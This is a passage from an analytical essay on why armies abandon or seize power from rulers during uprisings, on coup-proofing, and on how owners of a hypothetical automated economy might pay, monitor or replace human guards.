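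Nepal's army also stood aside. Police killed 19 people on 8 September 2025, when young Nepalis protested against corruption and a ban on social media. The next day crowds burned the parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' houses, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army deployed that night to restore order and then helped negotiate an interim government.

Madagascar's protests began in late September 2025 over water and electricity cuts. After more than two weeks and at least 22 deaths by the UN's count, CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and administration, told other soldiers to stop shooting and escorted protesters into the centre of the capital. Three days later its officers took power in a coup. The same unit had helped the president they removed, Andry Rajoelina, take power in 2009.

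Syria's army had fought for President Bashar al-Assad for more than a decade, although some of its conscripts deserted. When rebels attacked Aleppo on 27 November 2024, the army collapsed. Soldiers threw off their uniforms by the roadside, and about two thousand crossed into Iraq. Inflation had made army pay nearly worthless, and Assad's allies, Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, were busy or badly weakened. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but this could not help much if they did not expect the government to survive long enough to pay it. The rebels took Damascus four days later.

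In Iran, security forces fired on protesters in January 2026, no large unit broke away, and the regime survived the uprising. Shopkeepers had closed Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025 as the currency collapsed, and the protests soon spread across the country. On 8 and 9 January, security forces including the Revolutionary Guards and their Basij militia shot at crowds while the government cut off the internet. The government put the dead at 3,117, while HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, counted more than 7,000.

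Paine's argument fits Bangladesh, Nepal and Iran fairly well. The armies of Bangladesh and Nepal had left most of the shooting to others and could expect any new government to keep them. Many of Iran's protesters wanted to end the Islamic Republic, and the Revolutionary Guards would probably have lost their companies and perhaps their lives with it. Syria is harder to explain this way, since officers from Assad's Alawite minority had good reason to fear Islamist rebels. But Paine predicts loyalty from competent armies, and Assad's army was no longer competent by 2024.

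The findings of Dahl and colleagues fit Bangladesh, where the army shirked when facing a mostly unarmed crowd, and Syria, where soldiers deserted when facing armed opponents. CAPSAT changed sides during a largely unarmed campaign, which is less common. Four of the five rulers fell, but these cases don't show how often uprisings succeed, because crises in which armies abandon rulers attract the most attention. Georgia's government, for example, outlasted more than a year of daily protests.

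### What changes when nobody can strike

Automating production before force would take away the strike, one of an uprising's main tools. *Striking it Free* (2017) finds that campaigns are more likely to succeed, and less likely to fail, when national trade unions take part. It attributes this partly to the leverage unions have over the state.

In the NAVCO data, about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large defection. If none of those campaigns could have won in an automated economy, the success rate would fall from 53% to about 28%. This is probably too pessimistic, because some rulers gave in before their soldiers had to choose, and the data leave out quiet shirking. Still, uprisings would very likely depend much more on soldiers than they do now. Foreign pressure is a weak substitute, since Stephan and Chenoweth found that sanctions made no difference to nonviolent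 campaigns.

A crowd could still attack power lines and data centres. That would cost the owners money, but it would also make the protest violent, and in Algeria violence was associated with more support for repression, especially among senior officers. Unlike many of today's protesters, workers displaced by automation would lose no wages by staying in the street, which is an advantage because Williamson finds that shrinking crowds are one reason campaigns fade. But if the government paid them an allowance, it could cut off those payments, and their households might have no other income.

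Soldiers' families would be among the displaced, which ought to make soldiers reluctant to shoot. In Algeria, the chant about brothers moved conscripts towards restraint, but the evidence on volunteers points the other way. A ruler who needed few soldiers and could pay them well would probably hire volunteers. The guards in the earlier example, who each earned about 29 times the average income, could support many relatives, who would then also want the ruler to survive. If each guard had ten close relatives outside the force, those relatives would make up at most a tenth of the population. Nobody has studied soldiers paid this much, so how far they would still identify with everyone else is a guess.

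The protesters' demands would matter too. People with no other income would want a share of what the machines produce, and the guards are paid from the same output. Soldiers might agree that the owners take too much and still defend their own share, much as Brookings expected Algerian soldiers to defend their privileges. It would therefore help protesters to promise the guards that they would keep their pay. Something similar worked in Benin, where, according to a study that Grewal cites, the opposition used a national dialogue in 1989 to persuade the army that it would be better off under democracy. Among other things, the army would receive the equipment of a disbanded paramilitary force.

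Both the owners and the displaced could offer the guards a large share of output. Suppose that the machines produce 100 a year and the displaced live on 5 of it. The displaced could promise the guards 90 and still double their own income. The owners could match that offer and remain rich, because so few of them would share the remaining 10. This bidding could push the guards' share far above the 29 that was enough to prevent a coup in the earlier example, but only if the guards bargained as one body. If each regiment feared that another would accept an offer first, the guards could end up with much less.

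The owners could pay guards at once, whereas the crowd could pay only after it had won. Guards might discount the crowd's promise because nothing would force it to pay after winning (the commitment problem). Paine's argument suggests that guards would still have little reason to kill for the present government. As long as machines could not do their work, every new government would need guards, so they could expect to survive almost any change of regime. This would no longer hold once either side could build robot police, and guards would then have to consider which side was more likely to use the robots.

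## When the army that let a ruler fall takes charge

Soldiers who refuse to shoot at a crowd still have their weapons and their chain of command when the ruler falls. The crowd eventually goes home, and whoever governs next has to consider what the army wants. Political scientists have compared what followed several dozen uprisings of this kind. Most find that the more an army did to bring the ruler down, the less democratic the country became, though one large study suggests the opposite.

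### Revolutions with and without a defection

Ashley (2026), in *The Dark Side of Defection*, studied nonviolent revolutions around the world between 1945 and 2013. When security forces had defected during the revolution, the new regime was significantly more likely to suffer coups and civil wars, and it was less democratic. Ashley argues that defectors have their own reasons to turn on a new democracy, more opportunities to do so than other people, and the weapons to do it with. Earlier research was more optimistic, because countries generally become more democratic after nonviolent revolutions than after violent ones.

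Comparing revolutions only with one another ensures that the results do not simply reflect the difference between countries that had a revolution and countries that did not. It does not establish why some armies defected. An army that has long interfered in politics may be quicker to drop a ruler and also quicker to stage a coup five years later, in which case its habit of interfering, rather than the defection, would explain the coup.

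*The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*, by Rasler, Thompson and Bou Nassif, examines 36 successful revolts and how democratic each country was five and ten years later. The less the army had to do with toppling the regime, the more democratic the country was afterward. But nearly half of these revolts were in Europe, and ten of the 36 took place between 1989 and 1992, when Soviet backing for Eastern Europe's communist rulers was collapsing. Those countries had armies that played little part in the revolts, but they also had the European Union and NATO next door. Rasler and colleagues name region and the Cold War among the rival explanations, and so few cases make the explanations hard to tell apart.

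Defectors can also start a war. According to openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*, soldiers who defected early in the Libyan and Syrian uprisings took their weapons with them, regrouped as armed challengers and pushed the unarmed movements aside.

An unarmed revolution has trouble defending itself even if the army never defects, because it has no army of its own. *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* (Clarke, 2022) counts 98 attempts to restore the old regime after 123 revolutions between 1900 and 2015. Twenty-two succeeded, nearly all of them against governments that had come to power largely without violence. The likelihood that a restoration succeeds falls from about 50% after a nonviolent revolution to 10% after a very violent one. In Cuba, the government that came out of the unarmed uprising of 1933 fell to a coup after 100 days. Fidel Castro's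 Rebel Army, which took power in 1959, defeated at least three attempts to remove it, including the US-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs.

### Generals who step in during an uprising

Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, call it an *endgame coup* when soldiers seize power while a mass uprising is threatening a dictatorship. They found 77 uprisings between 1945 and 2014 that drew more than 50,000 people or 3% of the population, brought together different parts of society, and lasted at least a week unless the ruler resigned or crushed them sooner. Soldiers attempted a coup in 22 of them and succeeded every time.

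Members of the military leadership carried out 18 of the 22 endgame coups, whereas more junior officers were behind 58% of all coup attempts since 1950. Rulers who fell in endgame coups had been in office for about ten years on average, twice as long as those removed in ordinary coups, and had had time to make plotting difficult. An uprising makes it easier for generals to plot because it gives them a good reason to meet every day. They also have a reason to act, since they could lose rank and money if the whole regime falls, and may fear that an order to fire will split the army. Removing the ruler averts both dangers. Koehler and Albrecht therefore see these coups as conservative, with the generals giving up the ruler to keep the system.

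Serious unrest followed 4 of 17 endgame coups and 18 of 155 ordinary ones. After adjusting for the type of regime, income and earlier unrest, Koehler and Albrecht estimate that the risk was six times as high after an endgame coup as after an ordinary one. That estimate rests on at most four cases of unrest after endgame coups, so the true figure could easily be three or twelve. The risk of a sharp loss of democracy was 2.5 times as high as after an ordinary coup, but this result only just passes a lenient statistical test. That risk was not clearly different from the risk after rulers fell in other irregular ways, such as revolution or assassination.

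A country in the middle of an uprising is already unusual, so Koehler and Albrecht also tried to separate the effect of the coup from the effect of the protests. For every year of every dictatorship from 1952 to 2008, they estimated the odds that the country became a democracy, with separate terms for a recent uprising, a recent coup and a coup during an uprising. The estimates imply that an uprising without a coup multiplies the odds by about 8.6, compared with about 2.1 for an uprising with a coup.

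Koehler and Albrecht conclude that endgame coups promote autocracy. Their numbers support a little milder claim, that the generals remove about three quarters of the chance of democracy the protesters created, but leave the country more likely to democratize than a dictatorship where nothing happened. Even this may exaggerate the generals' effect, because they might step in mostly where the protesters were too divided to win alone.

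Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, reach the opposite conclusion about coups and protest. They measured every change in democracy between 1950 and 2019 on a scale from −10 to 10, and checked the dates so that no reform was attributed to a later coup. They estimate that in non-democracies, a successful coup alone makes a country less democratic, but a successful coup combined with mass protest makes it more democratic than protest alone does.

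| What happened | Koehler and Albrecht: odds of becoming a democracy, compared with a dictatorship where neither happened | Dahl and Gleditsch: first-year change in democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Mass protest, no coup | 8.6 times | +1.1 |
| Successful coup, no protest | 2.0 times | −1.0 |
| Mass protest and successful coup | 2.1 times | +1.7 |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Koehler and Albrecht look at whether a country became a democracy, while Dahl and Gleditsch count any step towards democracy, including small ones controlled by the generals. Dahl and Gleditsch also include smaller protest movements and protests that started after the coup. Both studies could be right if generals facing protests tend to concede something and then stop. The gains may not last, since Dahl and Gleditsch cite a finding that half of all democratic transitions after coups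 fail within ten years.

### Egypt, Sudan and Madagascar

Egypt's generals allowed an election and then reversed it. When Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February 2011, power went to the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a committee of senior officers that had been meeting without him. The council promised to rule for about six months but stayed for more than sixteen. In June 2012, while Egyptians were voting for a president, it gave itself the power to make laws and reduced the president's authority.

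The winner, Morsi, appeared to establish civilian control that August when he retired the defence minister, cancelled the council's decree and promoted Sisi to run the ministry. But the constitution of December 2012, which Neu says the army influenced, required the defence minister to be an officer and kept the details of the military budget from parliament. The next summer huge crowds demanded that Morsi go, and on 3 July 2013 Sisi removed him. Koehler and Albrecht count both 2011 and 2013 as endgame coups. The army kept its privileges throughout those two and a half years, so it could wait for the civilians to become unpopular.

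Demonstrations over the price of bread began in Sudan in December 2018, and on 11 April 2019 the army removed Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for almost thirty years. Thousands of protesters stayed camped outside army headquarters, demanding a civilian government. On 3 June security forces, mainly a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces, attacked the camp and killed more than a hundred of them.

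The protesters answered with a three-day general strike and, at the end of the month, an enormous march. In August the generals signed an agreement to share power with civilians on a ruling council, which a general would chair first and a civilian afterwards. Abdalla Hamdok, an economist, became prime minister. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan arrested Hamdok on 25 October 2021, before any civilian had chaired the council. Burhan stayed in power although donors froze hundreds of millions of dollars in aid. In April 2023 the army and the Rapid Support Forces, which had removed Bashir together, went to war with each other.

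Sudan had the coup and then the civil war that Ashley warns about. It also shows that a strike can influence an army that has already taken power. After the generals had removed Bashir and shot the protesters, workers stopped the capital, and the generals signed an agreement.

Madagascar's soldiers are at an earlier stage. Colonel Michael Randrianirina, whose unit changed sides during the 2025 protests, has led the country since 17 October 2025 and promised elections within 24 months. According to Mandimbisoa R. (2026), in *Transition de la Refondation*, the official plan counts the 24 months from January 2026 rather than October 2025, with a first vote in July 2027, probably on a new constitution, and a presidential election before December.

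Randrianirina told UN radio in September that he was a man of his word (allAfrica, *Le colonel Randrianirina sur la radio des Nations Unies*, 2026). He also said the country first needed a new electoral law and perhaps a reformed election commission. On 4 November the constitutional court ruled, at his request, that the referendum could come before the presidential vote (The Rio Times, *Madagascar Court Allows Constitution Vote*, 2026). A national consultation run by the churches is supposed to come before any vote, but it had not properly begun by 9 November (allAfrica, *Le chef de l'État fait le point sur la concertation nationale*, 2026). The Rio Times' *Madagascar May Hold Only One Vote in 2027* (2026) reports that by mid-November the government was treating the referendum as its main vote of 2027, and a presidential election that year looked harder to hold.

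A poor country with a discredited election commission would need time to prepare a vote in any case, so none of this proves bad faith. But when soldiers helped remove Madagascar's president in 2009, the transition was also supposed to take two years, and voters did not elect a new president until the end of 2013.

### Why soldiers withdrew in Portugal and Tunisia

Middle-ranking officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in a coup on 25 April 1974. They wanted to end the wars in Portugal's African colonies and change how the army was run, but did not originally aim for democracy. Crowds celebrated in the streets. For more than a year it was unclear who would rule, and many people feared a Marxist dictatorship because some of the officers were close to the Communist Party.

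Several things led the army to give up power. The colonies became independent within about nineteen months, which removed the officers' main grievance. The army was also divided between moderates and radicals. In April 1975 Portugal elected an assembly to write a constitution, and moderate parties won most of the votes. Dahl and Gleditsch cite research showing that anti-communist rallies that year strengthened moderate officers against radical ones. In November the moderates defeated a revolt by radical units. The moderates had needed civilian support to defeat their rivals in the army, and the civilians got a democracy in return. A council of officers could still block laws until 1982.

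Portugal's officers also had no old order to protect, unlike the generals in most endgame coups. Koehler and Albrecht expect coups to open the way to democracy more often when the plotters turn against part of the military leadership as well as the government, as the Portuguese captains did.

Tunisia's army did not take power in 2011, so it had little political role to give up. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had kept it small and relied on the police. Its officers had no business empire like that of Egypt's officers. Koehler and Albrecht write that members of the security establishment helped push Ben Ali out by signalling that he could not stay, but that this was not a coup. He fled on 14 January, a civilian became interim president, and Tunisians voted that October.

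Tunisian civilians were also better organised. Rasler and colleagues describe a comparison of the Arab uprisings by Jason Brownlee, Tarek Masoud and Andrew Reynolds. In Egypt, Islamic institutions dominated civil society, so Islamist parties won the first elections easily and their secular opponents welcomed the army back. Tunisia had strong labour unions, professional associations and women's groups as well as religious ones. When its politicians deadlocked in 2013, the main union federation called strikes and then led the talks that produced a compromise.

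Tunisia's democracy lasted about ten years, and the army stayed out of politics until a civilian brought it back in. In July 2021 the elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament, and soldiers blocked the gates when its speaker tried to enter.

### Who could send soldiers back when machines do the work

Most of what pushed these armies out, or kept them out, would be weaker if production were automated before force. Sudan's protesters and Tunisia's unions could stop the economy, which would be harder if machines did the work. Foreign lenders also had some influence, though not enough in Sudan. A country whose machines produced plenty would have little need to borrow. Tunisia's generals had no companies to protect, but generals who took over an automated economy would have more wealth to protect than any army before them.

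The earlier example gives a rough estimate of how large a strike must be before a ruling army gains by giving up power. When people do the work, each soldier in a ruling army would receive about 3,968 a year, compared with a loyalty wage of about 1,189 for serving someone else. If a civilian government offered that wage, soldiers would gain by accepting it only while a strike was shutting down more than about 70% of the economy. Very few strikes have shut down that much. Sudan's generals gave way to a much smaller shutdown, perhaps because they feared for their own unity or wanted foreign recognition, so the model probably understates what workers can achieve. When machines do the work, a strike does not reduce the soldiers' income.

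Citizens could still protest. Clarke suggests that the best defence for an unarmed revolution may be to stay mobilised, so that it can answer any attempt to restore the old regime with more mass protest. *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that about two thirds of democratic revolutions survive, more than would be expected given their lack of reliable security forces. But Sudan's protesters had stayed mobilised, and Burhan took over anyway. In an automated economy, guards who defected could easily take the owners' place without improving anyone else's position.

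One objection is that an army is too large to rule as one person. If the security forces are 1% of a population of 50 million, half a million armed people have to agree on who is in charge and who gets what. Soldiers who govern also have to divide the work, and those who command troops may come to resent those who run ministries. Rasler and colleagues note that armies sometimes give up power because staying would break their own chain of command. They also quote a finding by the political scientist Barbara Geddes that military regimes have a 31% likelihood of becoming more stable and democratic, compared with 16% for regimes built around one person.

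Coup leaders are insecure. According to Dahl and Gleditsch, fewer than half of them survive two years in power and fewer than a quarter survive six. This insecurity gives them reasons to look for support outside the army, as Portugal's moderates did. Elections may also offer them a safer way out of power. About 2% of leaders who leave office by regular means are in prison or dead within a year, compared with nearly 37% of those who lose power irregularly. These reasons to seek outside support or hold elections don't depend on citizens having jobs.

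Quarrels among soldiers are a good reason to doubt that their rule would be stable, but a weaker reason to expect popular control. Soldiers could settle their quarrels by voting among themselves or by sharing the machines' output between regiments, without asking the other 99% of people. They could also fight, as Sudan's two forces did. Civilians would gain from a split only if one side thought their support was worth making concessions for. Portugal's moderates wanted that support partly because they would have to run a country that depended on civilians' work and taxes. Generals who owned the machines would need civilians mainly for crowds that made a rival look illegitimate. They might offer an election in return, but a larger allowance would probably require them to give up less.

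## How rulers keep their guards in check

Armies that take power often quarrel among themselves, and a ruler who fears the army can encourage divisions within it beforehand. *Coup-proofing* is political scientists' term for the measures a ruler takes to make a coup harder. The main ones are rival units, promotion by loyalty or kinship, purges, rotation of commanders, a share of the spoils, and informers. Most of them weaken the forces' fighting ability or their loyalty during mass protests. But if they work well enough, guards could stay poor even in an automated economy that depended on them.

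### Rival units

Many rulers build a second armed force that takes no orders from the army, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia. Researchers call this *counterbalancing*. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies it, told Hamilton College that the extra force also needs access to the centres of power to intercept a coup.

De Bruin found in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers with rival forces. The data cover 110 countries over fifty years and come from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

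De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve failed and four successful, and found that rival forces protect rulers more by resisting coups than by making it hard for commanders, who seldom meet, to plot together. Members of a presidential guard or militia expect a new military government to disband or demote them, so they have a reason to fight it. In an automated economy they would have a stronger reason, because disbanded guards would have no other jobs to go to.

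Rival forces do not reduce the number of coup attempts. A ruler who creates a new rival force is more likely to face an attempt the next year, probably because the army resents it. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's later book, new militias and intelligence services raise the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no clear effect. The case studies fit this only partly. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita's militia did not save him from a coup in Mali in 1968, but Kwame Nkrumah's presidential guard also failed to save him from one in Ghana in 1966.

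De Bruin also acknowledges that the cause could run the other way, since a ruler who senses a plot is more likely to set up a new guard. Jerg Gutmann, an economist at the University of Hamburg who has studied the same question, doubts that rival forces do much to prevent coups.

A coup that meets armed resistance can turn into a civil war. Soldiers in the Dominican Republic took power without bloodshed in 1963, but a second coup in 1965 started a war. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces grew under Omar al-Bashir partly as a check on the army, and the two forces went to war in 2023.

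Setting up rival forces to prevent coups also weakens an army against other enemies. Powell (2017) reviews research finding that coup-proofing reduces coups but substantially weakens a state's military capacity. Units that never train together are worse at fighting together. Rulers partly intend this, because joint exercises would give the units' commanders a chance to plot.

### How much division would save the owners

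In the earlier example of an automated economy, the guards' payroll as a share of output is close to the chance that a coup succeeds. If the owners cut that chance from 30% to 15%, the payroll falls from about 29% of output to about 15%. If they cut it to 5%, the payroll falls below 6%.

The main argument against a praetorian class is that guards can demand a large share only if they could plausibly take it by force, even though the owners might need them desperately. Guards who expect other guards to shoot at them could not plausibly take it.

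Dividing the guards increases what each member of a winning force would gain from a takeover. Suppose the owners split the guards into two equal forces, and one of them could seize the machines and shut the other out. Each winner would receive 20,000 instead of 10,000. Even if a single force had only a 15% chance of success, half the original figure, the payroll would still be about 29% of output. With ten equal forces, the owners would save money only if each force's chance of success were below about 3%.

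Nine forces could defeat a tenth, so such low chances are plausible, but only if the other nine are willing to fight. Commanders who are unsure who will win often wait. The forces could also plot together and agree to share, which would put the owners back at 30%. A promise to share would be hard to trust, because the largest force could break it once the owners were gone.

Past coups are a poor guide to the chance that a coup would succeed. Timoneda and co-authors note that about half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, but soldiers mostly attempt coups they think they can win. The chance for an ordinary army at an ordinary time must be far lower than one in two.

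Keeping rival forces equal is harder than creating them. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have outgrown the regular army they were meant to balance. A ruler who relies on one force to contain another has a reason to keep favouring it, and may end up with a new praetorian guard in place of the old one.

### Relatives, purges and rotation

Iraqi president Saddam Hussein did not rely only on rivalry among his guards. After losing the Gulf War and facing Shia and Kurdish uprisings, he created a Special Republican Guard under his younger son, Qusay. Besides fellow Sunnis, its members included loyal tribesmen and relatives from around his home town of Tikrit. They expected to lose almost everything if he fell, and he stayed in power until the United States invaded in 2003.

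Kinship has an advantage over sworn loyalty because officers cannot fake being related to the ruler. Putting relatives in command also discourages plotters elsewhere in the army, who know that some units will not join them. But a ruler who promotes cousins passes over more competent officers.

Purges remove officers whom the ruler suspects and frighten the rest. They are risky because an officer who expects to lose his post, or his life, has a reason to act first. Rulers therefore tend to purge when they feel safe. A failed coup gives them an opportunity, because the plotters have exposed themselves and few people want to defend them. Timoneda and co-authors find that dictators use failed coups to take more personal control, and *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) finds a moderate increase in rival forces after failed coups. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan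 purged soldiers and civil servants after the failed coup of 2016. If guards tried to seize an automated economy and failed, their successors would probably have less leverage.

A ruler can also move commanders from post to post, so that none has time to build a personal following. But a newly arrived general is less likely to know which officers are unhappy. Moving whole units can be more dangerous. In 1958 the Iraqi monarchy ordered troops to Jordan to support its king, but they marched on Baghdad instead and killed the royal family.

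In *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (2022), Chin, Song and Wright estimate what personal control of this kind does to protest. They scored every dictatorship from 1946 to 2010 on five signs of it:

- paramilitary units loyal to the dictator personally
- direct control of the security forces
- a free hand in appointing senior officers
- promotion for loyalty
- purges for disloyalty

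Chin and colleagues found that a major nonviolent uprising began in only 3.8% of the years they studied. When a dictator's personal control rose by one standard deviation, a clear but not extreme increase, the yearly risk fell by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, or between a third and a half. The researchers think people stay at home because they expect loyal forces to shoot and others to stay at home too. Loyal forces also break up small protests before they can grow.

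Across 181 uprisings, dictators with more personal control used more repression. The effect was strongest in the first year and had disappeared by the fifth. Just over half of the uprisings lasted only a year, so the early effect is usually the one that matters.

The same rise in personal control also made a transition to democracy less likely. The average dictatorship had about a 2% chance a year of becoming a democracy, and the rise lowered that chance by 1 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the method. The smaller estimates are more believable, because the largest would put the average chance below zero, but even the smallest would halve it.

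Rulers may tighten their control when they are already secure, which would make the control look more effective than it is. The three researchers added dozens of other factors to their analysis, such as differences between countries and periods, and the results held. They also warn that taking personal control raises the risk of a coup in the short term, because some officers can see that they are about to lose out.

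Guards' competence might matter less to the owners of an automated economy than it did to Saddam Hussein. Chin and colleagues argue that dispersing an unarmed crowd is more a test of loyalty than a complex military operation. Owners who mainly feared their own population could rely on guards who were loyal but mediocre. If they also had a dangerous neighbour, they could lose the country by relying on such guards.

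### A share of the spoils

Rulers also buy loyalty with money, land and equipment. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* argues that soldiers with more resources should be less willing to stage a coup but more capable of carrying one out. A new armoured brigade raises the guards' chance of success, so it also raises the loyalty wage they can demand. Owners who wanted to keep that wage low would spend more on houses and pensions and less on tanks.

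A ruler who takes spoils back from the army risks a coup. Neu (2021) studied all the nonviolent campaigns against authoritarian governments between 1950 and 2011 to find out why some armies defect during an uprising while others stage a coup. Neu found that an army was more likely to stage a coup if the dictator had taken power with its help and later built a civilian party so that he no longer needed to share power with the officers. Moussa Traoré of Mali had done this before officers removed him during mass protests in 1991. The protests continued, and the officers formed a government with civilians that held elections the next year.

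Dictators who take personal control of the security forces are more likely to face defection. Officers resent the dictator's favourites, but the favourites watch for plots, and a divided army has trouble acting together. Benin's President Mathieu Kérékou appointed loyalists to old and new forces, but in 1990 the army supported the national conference that took away his power.

If Neu is right, coup-proofing partly replaces the danger of a coup with the danger of defection. The difference would matter to guards in an automated economy because they would gain the machines from a coup but only what the crowd was willing to promise from defecting.

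### Divided forces in an uprising

Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, also found that security forces are more likely to defect when a ruler has used many kinds of coup-proofing. This may explain why some dictatorships look stable and then collapse within weeks. Chin and colleagues agree that some defection becomes more likely once people are protesting. They expect the forces to split, with favoured units fighting on and neglected ones leaving, as happened after 2011 in Libya, Syria and Yemen, which all ended up in civil war.

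A state can have several armed forces without intending them to fight each other. India has many because preparing for war with Pakistan and fighting insurgencies at home require different troops. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, calls this kind of division *differentiation* and expects it to make forces more loyal, because well-trained and well-equipped units are more confident of beating an uprising and so have less reason to join it.

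Dworschak tested this on 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006, counting each year of a campaign separately. The measure of specialisation starts at 3 for a country with a single force and rises as forces become more numerous and more unequal in size. In an otherwise average country with a low risk of coups, the predicted chance that some forces would join the opposition in a given year was 76% at a score of 3 and 14% at a score of 5.

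These figures are easy to overrate. A country needs about five separate forces, one much larger than the rest, to score 5, and the typical country in the data scored 4.3. "Low risk" means a risk of coups close to the lowest in the data. Dworschak's published estimates imply that at a typical risk of coups, more division would lower the chance of defection from about 42% to 16%. At high risk, more division probably makes defection more likely, as Dahl found for rival forces.

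Under President Habib Bourguiba, Tunisia's army was well funded, trained its brigades together and usually left crowd control to the interior ministry's police. Its officers disliked helping to put down the uprisings of 1978 and 1984, but they obeyed. Under his successor, Ben Ali, the army was small and underfunded, and the units that first abandoned Ben Ali in 2011 were among the least able to deal with a crowd.

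Dworschak's argument seems to conflict with Paine's argument that a competent army can safely let its ruler fall. Both may be right, because Dworschak counts only forces that openly joined the opposition. Officers who keep their troops in barracks, as Bangladesh's did in 2024, are harder to classify and closer to what Paine has in mind.

Owners of an automated economy would like the Indian arrangement but might not be able to have it. Dworschak's measure of coup risk includes weak civil society, so a country whose workers had lost their unions along with their jobs would probably score as high-risk. The machines would also be an unusually large prize for anyone who staged a coup. Both factors would push the owners towards rival forces, which are more likely to break apart in an uprising.

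The balance still seems to favour the ruler. Chin and colleagues found that democracy was less likely under rulers with personal control, and their estimates already allow for any extra defections because they include every year, with or without an uprising. These rulers were, if anything, slightly more likely to lose power to coups and rebellions, although this result is uncertain.

### Informers and machines that watch soldiers

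Plotters are most exposed at the start, when one officer has to ask another to join. Rulers therefore place informers in every regiment. An officer who cannot tell who reports to the palace will not ask. But soldiers who distrust each other fight badly. Officers also hate being spied on, which may be why coup attempts tend to follow the creation of new intelligence services in De Bruin's data.

AI could greatly reduce the labor this kind of watching takes. A secret police once needed a person to read each letter, but software can go through the messages of an entire army. The uses documented by late 2026 were more modest. Israel's army developed an AI system called Morpheus to scan the public social media accounts of about 170,000 soldiers, according to Israel National News. It looks for text, photos and videos that reveal bases or weapons. Ynetnews' *IDF deploys new AI system to track soldiers’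 social media leaks* attributes the system to repeated leaks that Iran, Hamas and Hezbollah had exploited. A soldier who posts something sensitive gets an automatic order to delete it and, in serious cases, a phone call from an information security officer. In November 2025 the army was still waiting for full legal approval, Misbar (2025) reported. Morpheus is meant to catch careless posts, but the same software could search for complaints about the government.

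As of July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate whether staff were trustworthy from their text, voices and faces, according to Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?* Critics say that such inferences have no scientific basis and would compound errors. After Sternstein's outlet asked about these concerns, the agency that vets people for security clearances said that its current work on polygraphs did not use generative AI, large language models or the reading of emotions from faces.

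Even a good test for plotters would flag mostly loyal soldiers, because plotters are so rare. Suppose that 50 people in an army of 500,000 are planning a coup, and that a test catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 45 plotters and about 5,000 loyal soldiers. A ruler who purged them all would create thousands of enemies. If the ruler instead tested only a few hundred senior officers, and five of them were plotting, about half of those flagged would be guilty.

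Monitoring equipment may be more useful to rulers than trying to judge what soldiers think. Software that tracked fuel, ammunition and vehicles could warn rival units within minutes that a regiment had left its barracks at night. De Bruin's cases suggest that coups fail mainly because someone resists, so faster warning could make a coup less likely to succeed, which could let rulers pay their guards less.

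The people who run a system that monitors the army for disloyalty would know more about the army than its own commanders. They could hide their own plot or accuse a rival of one. South Korea's Defense Security Command had the job of watching the army for disloyalty. After the head of the civilian intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee in October 1979, the command's chief, General Chun Doo-hwan, took over the investigation. That December Chun used the investigation to arrest the army chief of staff, and the next year he became president.

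Chun also had friends who commanded troops. Watchers without troops are weaker. In 1953, a few months after Stalin's death, army officers helped arrest Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police. Joseph Wright, who co-wrote the study of personal control, makes a related criticism of research on secret police in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable. He argues that security organisations anticipate a ruler's attempts to constrain them and react, so a ruler cannot design them as if they were passive tools. The same should apply to the staff of a monitoring system.

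The loyalty wage formula suggests that such people would each be paid a great deal, but that their total pay would be a small share of output. Suppose that 100 people run the monitoring in a country of 50 million, and that they have a 5% chance of taking over the automated economy. In the simplest version of the formula, the owners would have to pay them almost 5% of output. If each extra coin is worth less to them than the last, as in the earlier adjustment that values income by its square root, about a quarter of 1% would be enough. Each would still earn about 1,200 times the average income. Owners could easily afford this, and very little of the money would go to ordinary soldiers.

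## Replacing the guards with machines

Dividing guards, watching them and buying their loyalty all cost money, and the owners of an automated economy could save most of it by using machines as guards instead. In the earlier example, where machines produce everything and a coup has a 30% chance of success, loyal guards take about 29% of output every year. The more they take, the more the owners would gain by replacing them. Guards can see this too, and they keep their weapons until the replacements arrive.

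### The last year on the payroll

Acemoglu and colleagues showed that soldiers are expensive to keep loyal when they expect a new democracy to disband them soon. Owners waiting for robot soldiers would have much the same problem with their human guards, although the paper does not mention robots.

The ordinary loyalty wage only pays soldiers to put off a coup for a year. In the last year before machines replace them, soldiers have no later chance to stage one, so a single payment has to be worth as much as everything they might gain from a coup.

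In the symbols of the earlier formula, a coup offers a chance γ of receiving w(M), a soldier's income under military rule, every year instead of a, an ex-soldier's income. The extra income starts next year and never stops. One coin a year on those terms is worth β/(1−β) coins today, or 19 coins when β is 0.95. The last year's pay therefore has to be at least

w = (β/(1−β)) · γ · (w(M) − a)

In the earlier example, w(M) is 10,000 and a is 100. At a 30% chance of success, the formula gives 19 × 0.3 × 9,900, or about 56,400 per guard. That is why the whole payroll came to more than five times a year's output.

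The owners have only one year's output to give, which is 10,000 per guard. Setting w equal to w(M) gives the highest chance of success at which they could still prevent a coup:

γ ≤ ((1−β)/β) · w(M)/(w(M) − a)

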